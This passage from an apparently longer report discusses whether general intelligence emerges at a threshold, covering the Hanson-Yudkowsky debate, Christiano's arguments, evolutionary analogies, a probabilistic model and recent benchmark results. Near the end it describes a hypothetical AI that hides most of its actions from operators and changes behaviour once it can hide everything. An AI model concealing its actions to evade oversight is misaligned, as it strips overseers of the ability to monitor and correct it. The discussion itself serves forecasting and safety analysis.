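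People who want to keep AGI as the target can reply that the value of a narrow milestone depends on the theory behind it. Automated AI research matters because of what it is supposed to cause, and forecasters disagree about that. Some people expect it to transform the economy and others doubt it, so METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict its effects under several hypothetical conditions. If the doubters are right, a company might automate its laboratory and little might change outside it. AGI, defined by the work it can do, would still measure what most people want to know, which is whether a machine can do their job.

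The narrow milestones are also harder to observe than they sound. Whether a company has an Automated Coder depends on how it would choose between firing its engineers and giving up AI. No company will have to make that choice, so judging this means guessing. Most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, whereas anyone can test a public model on office work.

Forecasts of AI research and forecasts of general ability are about different things, and a forecaster who can publish both has little reason to choose between them. The AI Futures Project publishes both. Its most demanding milestone short of superintelligence covers virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group labels it "AGI" in the charts that track its forecasts since 2021.

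## Whether general intelligence arrives at a threshold

People who agree about present trends in AI can still expect very different takeoffs, because they disagree about what general intelligence is. Some think a system either has it or lacks it, while others think it is a sum of many abilities, so a system can have part of it. Both sides mostly use the term to mean the ability to work out how to handle almost any problem a person could, including unfamiliar ones.

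If general intelligence is a single ability that a system either has or lacks, a system that acquires it should suddenly be able to do many new things. If it is a sum of parts, developers can add them one by one, and systems should gradually become more useful. But a system could acquire the single ability in a weak form and take years to get good at using it. Separate parts could also produce a sudden jump if they were of little use until the last one was in place.

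Sudden progress is also different from fast progress. Samuel Martin, in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), calls progress discontinuous only if a new pattern of growth begins, with a step up in ability or in how fast it improves. A takeoff could finish within a year and still be continuous by this definition.

Most technologies improve continuously, because they combine many small inventions and work fairly well without some of them. Martin gives the example of the gun. The 15th-century arquebus hit harder than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate, and better guns followed step by step. Powered flight improved suddenly, largely because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons did too, because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until several breakthroughs come together. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress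 around the development of AGI* lists only about five verified cases, and several likely ones, in which one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Many companies are competing to build AGI, so neglect is unlikely to cause a jump, and anyone who predicts one has to argue that intelligence, like a chain reaction, doesn't appear until several breakthroughs come together.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

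In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether general intelligence arrives at a threshold. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011, and a summary by Kaj Sotala. "Foom" is their word for an AI's runaway growth. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

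Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the facts, routines and strategies it has picked up). He thought content mattered far more, and compared a mind to New York. The city's roads and subways may be in the wrong places, but few people would move to a better-planned city built from scratch, because most of New York's value lies in what is already there. If minds are like this, AI will improve through a huge number of small additions by many groups, and no group will get far ahead.

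Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as a single machine, more like a car than a city. He thought a better design could learn all kinds of content faster, as the scientific method had let people learn faster about many subjects. He also thought that getting most of the design right might achieve very little, just as dialing 90% of a phone number correctly does not reach the right person or even someone similar.

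Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should succeed where self-improving toolmakers had not. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team developed hypertext and video conferencing years before most people had heard of them, yet it never pulled ahead of the world, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25%, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. He argued that an AI that redesigned its own thinking would be improving the part that matters most. Hanson replied that economies are already full of loops in which one improvement helps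 another, and that these loops very rarely produce runaway growth.

Events since then have not entirely supported either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which he expected serious AI projects to import that knowledge if knowing a lot was as important as Cyc's founder believed. Instead, companies trained fairly simple learning programs on raw text. The resulting models picked up thousands of skills that nobody had built separately, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a mind.

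But the training took enormous amounts of text and computing power, and in 2011 Hanson had credited most successes in AI to cheaper hardware and the combination of many small contributions. Genewein and colleagues similarly attribute most of the recent gains in algorithmic efficiency to small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs. Several companies also have models with similar scores, so no one project has left the others behind. A learning program can evidently be simple while its abilities grow gradually with data and computing power.

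### Generality as all or nothing

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that general intelligence is binary, so a system either has it or doesn't. The main analogy is Turing-completeness. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Rules that fall just short of this can't carry out some computations, however fast the machine that follows them. The paper argues that people can similarly understand any system by grouping its details into larger ideas, such as thinking about a market instead of individual traders, and that pen and paper can make up for our limited working memory.

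The analogy is weaker than it looks because Turing-completeness assumes unlimited time and memory. Turing-completeness is also easy to achieve, as the author acknowledges. A hobbyist can build a Turing-complete computer from simple logic gates, but it would run a modern language model far too slowly to be useful. A machine that becomes universal in this sense may be able to do hardly any more in a day than it could before.

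Even if universality is binary, progress toward it could be smooth. The qualities that lead to it, such as how general a system's learned rules are, could improve steadily until they are good enough. Whether anything dramatic then happens depends on what the system can do with its universality.

Nuclear fission shows how a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses it to explain why steady progress on benchmarks is not very reassuring. Adding a little uranium to a reactor is enough to raise the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to from 0.99 to 1.01. If the reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 1,000 generations there will almost certainly be none left at the lower rate and about 21 million at the higher one.

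In AI, the proposed chain reaction is that a general system could keep building on its own ideas without waiting for people or experiments to correct it. The usual objection is that AI research already has feedback loops, since AI helps researchers build better AI. Someone who expects a jump needs to explain why the new loop would be so much stronger than the existing ones.

On the binary view, the first general AI might still be weak at first, just as people with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. According to the essay, this delay is likely to be very short, because developers will probably be using far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs.

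On this view, the language models of the time lacked generality and worked by filling in templates. A model told that a nonsense word equals −1, then asked for 3 plus that word, answers 2. The explanation offered is that the model already has a slot for variable names. But almost any success could come from some template, so it is hard to see what result would prove that a model was general.

The author commits to one prediction, that a system without general intelligence can't contribute much to intellectual progress. In 2026 AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and, with some human guidance, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November. If these systems are general in the author's sense, they became so without an obvious jump. If they aren't, a system can do important original work without being general. Either possibility is awkward for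 the binary view, though its defenders could say that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check every step.

### An AI with one ability missing

Martin proposes a test case that separates the two sides. It uses a list of missing abilities from *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley:

- understanding language as people do
- cumulative learning, which builds on what the system has learned before
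- discovering new sets of actions, so that it can plan in larger steps, such as "book a flight", instead of single keystrokes
- managing its own mental activity, for example by deciding what to think about next

Suppose an AI is good at perception and at everything on the list except managing its own mental activity. Paul Christiano would expect it to be nearly as capable as an AI with every ability on the list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would expect it to be far less capable. Martin guesses it would be well ahead of the AI of 2020 but behind a very advanced system, though he doesn't know how seriously to take that guess.

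If this AI were asked to find out why a factory's output had fallen, it could read the maintenance reports, learn how the machines work and invent new checks, but it might spend a week pursuing the first explanation it thought of. It might do almost as well as a complete system if an engineer told it every morning what to look into next, but left alone it might never find the fault. So Christiano could be right about how useful it would be to a company with engineers, and MIRI could be right about what it could do by itself.

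In a footnote, the author of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives this as a reason to expect AI's economic value to rise fairly smoothly. People can supply whatever an AI lacks, whereas a wild animal has to be reasonably good at everything it needs to survive. But relying on people limits how fast the work can go. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and AI does its share a hundred times as fast:

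| Share of the job that AI does | Time for the whole job | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1 |
| 50% | about 5 hours | 2 |
| 90% | 65 minutes | 9 |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 50 |
| 100% | 6 minutes | 100 |

If AI goes straight from doing 90% of the work to doing all of it, the work suddenly speeds up elevenfold. If it reaches 99% first, the final step only doubles the speed. The size of the jump therefore depends on how much of the work people were still doing just before it.

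AI Impacts considers a related argument. A machine can replace a person at a job only once it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will probably be far better than people at some parts. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough for every road may already be superb at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they arrive. AI Impacts replies that this happens whenever one technology replaces another, but large jumps are still rare, partly because people usually adopt a new technology alongside the old one.

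### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is the most popular evidence for a threshold. In a few million years, our ancestors went from living much like other apes to building cities, and then spacecraft. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have broadly the same parts, and we have no special module for engineering. In 2008 Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general intelligence might be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

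*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Christiano had replaced Hanson as the main advocate of gradual progress by the time he published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018. Christiano argued that chimps "are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction, which has little to do with technology or science. Simple changes might have made chimps much better at technology and science, but evolution didn't select for those changes. Companies do want their AI to be useful, so they should find such changes early and improve usefulness step by step.

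AI Impacts infers from this argument that someone who set out to build human-like ability could make a mind with a chimp-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat worse. The history of language models fits this fairly well, because AI has passed through stages of partial competence that evolution skipped. Early language models wrote mediocre essays and buggy software, which no animal does, and later models improved on them.

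Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the argument in a written exchange. Yudkowsky said the most important fact missing from Christiano's objection is that evolution made only a small change to a brain that was good at chimpanzee problems, and the result could eventually handle nuclear physics, metallurgy and much else it had never evolved to do. He concluded that a small change can open up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might find a similar change before their less general systems had much effect on the economy.

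He also rejected the idea that a forerunner with 95% of the technology should have a large fraction of the effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. The example shows that value can be very uneven, but winning a market depends on beating rivals as well as on having good ideas. A slightly worse AI can still write useful software, even though a slightly worse shop may lose its customers to Amazon.

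*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's argument in more detail. It splits the argument into two claims, giving a rough probability of 50% that simple changes would have made chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If the claims are independent, the probability that both hold is 15%. The second claim is doubtful because people overlook things too. For example, many researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969.

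Culture could also have a threshold. If a skill passes from one learner to the next, and each has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the first mistake comes, on average, with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. Steady improvements in memory and attention could therefore make culture much more valuable quite suddenly, even if evolution had been favouring it all along.

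Hanson also thinks culture explains the gap between humans and chimps, and he agrees that it brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it. But AI may not still have this threshold to cross, because language models start with a large part of human culture in their training data. *If Anyone Builds It* also concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for machines that had some knowledge of both from the start. Evolution shows that a threshold for some kind of intelligence is possible, but it is poor evidence that AI has yet to cross one.

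### Putting a number on the analogies

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to make such arguments explicit by mapping the main disagreements about the risks of advanced AI and connecting them in software that can work with probabilities. It started with analogies from human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI and current machine learning. These all bear on how hard it is to make an AI near the human level slightly more intelligent. If it is easy, a sudden burst of progress is more likely.

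The model treats the truth of a claim separately from its relevance to AI. Biologists may be able to find out whether our ancestors' intelligence rose quickly without much stronger selection for it, but it is harder to determine how much this would tell us about AI. The model combines truth and relevance using Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far to change a belief in response to evidence.

Here is a single update with invented numbers. Imagine 100 possible worlds. Improvements near the human level are easy in 30 of them and hard in 70. The claim about our ancestors is true in 60% of the easy worlds and 30% of the hard ones:

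| | Improvements are easy | Improvements are hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Claim is false | 12 | 49 | 61 |

If biologists established that the claim was true, only the 39 worlds in the top row would remain. Improvements are easy in 18 of those, so the probability that they are easy would rise from 30% to 46%. If the claim turned out to be false, the probability would fall to 20% (12 out of 61). If the claim had an even chance of being true, the probability would be 33%, halfway between the two. On these numbers, someone could study human evolution for years and have reason to change their forecast by only three percentage points.

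The model also assumes that the analogies are independent of one another once we know whether improvements are easy. If so, four more pieces of evidence as strong as the first would raise the probability from 46% to 93%. But the analogies probably overlap. If the brain repeats one simple circuit many times, evolution could have enlarged it quickly, so the evidence from the brain and from evolution would partly reflect the same fact. Counting both in full would lead to overconfidence. The model is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling who is right.

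### How abrupt each route would be

The chance of a jump also depends on how developers reach general intelligence.

| Route | What people can use along the way | Where a jump could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Services that improve one by one | Each service as soon as it works | A service that develops other services no longer needs human help |
| Brain emulation | Research models, but few workers | The first copy that can hold down a job |
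| One model that developers scale up | Every earlier version | A new ability that improves most tasks at once |

Drexler's collection of AI services is the most gradual route. A better translation service makes translation cheaper and has little effect on anything else. The main exception is the service that develops other services. If it needed human help with 10% of its work one month and none the next, new services could start to appear much faster.

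Brain emulation is the most abrupt case. A brain model with a serious error in it might produce something like a seizure rather than a mind that works slightly more slowly. An incomplete emulation could still have some abilities; one that couldn't form new memories, for example, might still manage a conversation. But few employers would want it, and emulation would have hardly any effect on the economy until it could do useful work.

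Once an emulation could work, its owners could copy it and run it faster than a person. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, pointed out that a project with thousands of experts could suddenly have millions, all starting with the same aims. AI Impacts doubts that easy copying causes jumps, because all software is easy to copy and a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse. This argument is good for language models but poor for the first working emulation, which might have no slightly worse predecessor.

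Even so, the economic effects could take time. Hanson expected the first emulations to cost more than human workers. If one cost $4,000 an hour and the cost halved every year, it would take almost seven years to undercut a person paid $40 an hour. Hanson thought engineers would quickly cut the cost by several factors of ten, which would shorten the wait a lot. He still expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept emulations, and the leading project to be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. Emulation could also arrive after other kinds of AI were already doing most of the work, in which case it would change much less.

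Scaling up a single model falls in between. People can use every earlier version, and larger training runs usually bring predictable gains. But the same model does many kinds of work, so an improvement to something like long-term memory would affect them all at once. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* distinguishes ideas that replace computing power from ideas that make better use of it. If an idea of the second kind doubles what each computer can do, it adds a hundred times as much capacity when there are a hundred times as many computers. A company that finds such an idea late could therefore make a bigger jump than one that finds it early.

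### The record of 2025 and 2026

METR's time horizons seem to show gradual progress, because no single model accounts for most of the rise since March 2025. Companies release models in batches, so users would see even a steady trend as a series of jumps. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model released four months after the previous one should have about twice the time horizon.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a jump. The best scores went from below 1% to nearly perfect within months, and much of the change came from letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning instead of relying on its own notes. This is the closest result so far to Martin's test case, and it gives some support to MIRI's view, because supplying one missing ability made a very large difference.

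That same autumn, however, Astra still failed at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a system can apparently cross a threshold at one kind of task without crossing one for work in general.

The uneven abilities of current systems also favour the view that general intelligence has parts. AI can prove famous conjectures but still struggles to tell which of its own findings matter. If general intelligence depended entirely on one final component, we would not expect AI to develop mathematical research ability so far ahead of ordinary research judgement. People who believe in a threshold can reply that systems have uneven abilities like these before they reach it.

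There is better evidence against a version of the threshold view in which AI does little for AI research until it is about as good as a human researcher. In Martin's continuous scenario, AI speeds up research slightly at first and then more and more. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which fits that scenario well. However, the estimate is very uncertain, and the speed-up could still become abrupt later.

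None of these results can rule out a threshold further ahead, since a reactor would also produce smooth curves just before it became critical. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that nobody knows which change in the human brain mattered most, so nobody can judge how close a model is to a similar change. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for a jump, but it doesn't make one more likely.

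Tests of ability could also miss a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason. A small, smooth gain in ability could therefore cause a large change in behaviour, and earlier test scores would give little sign of it.

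Economic growth may eventually provide a clearer test. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one, while Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until there is an AI powerful enough to bypass the obstacles that normally limit the economy. Growth has not yet taken off, which is compatible with both forecasts. A four-year doubling would show that Yudkowsky was wrong, but evidence that he was right would come only when growth suddenly jumped.
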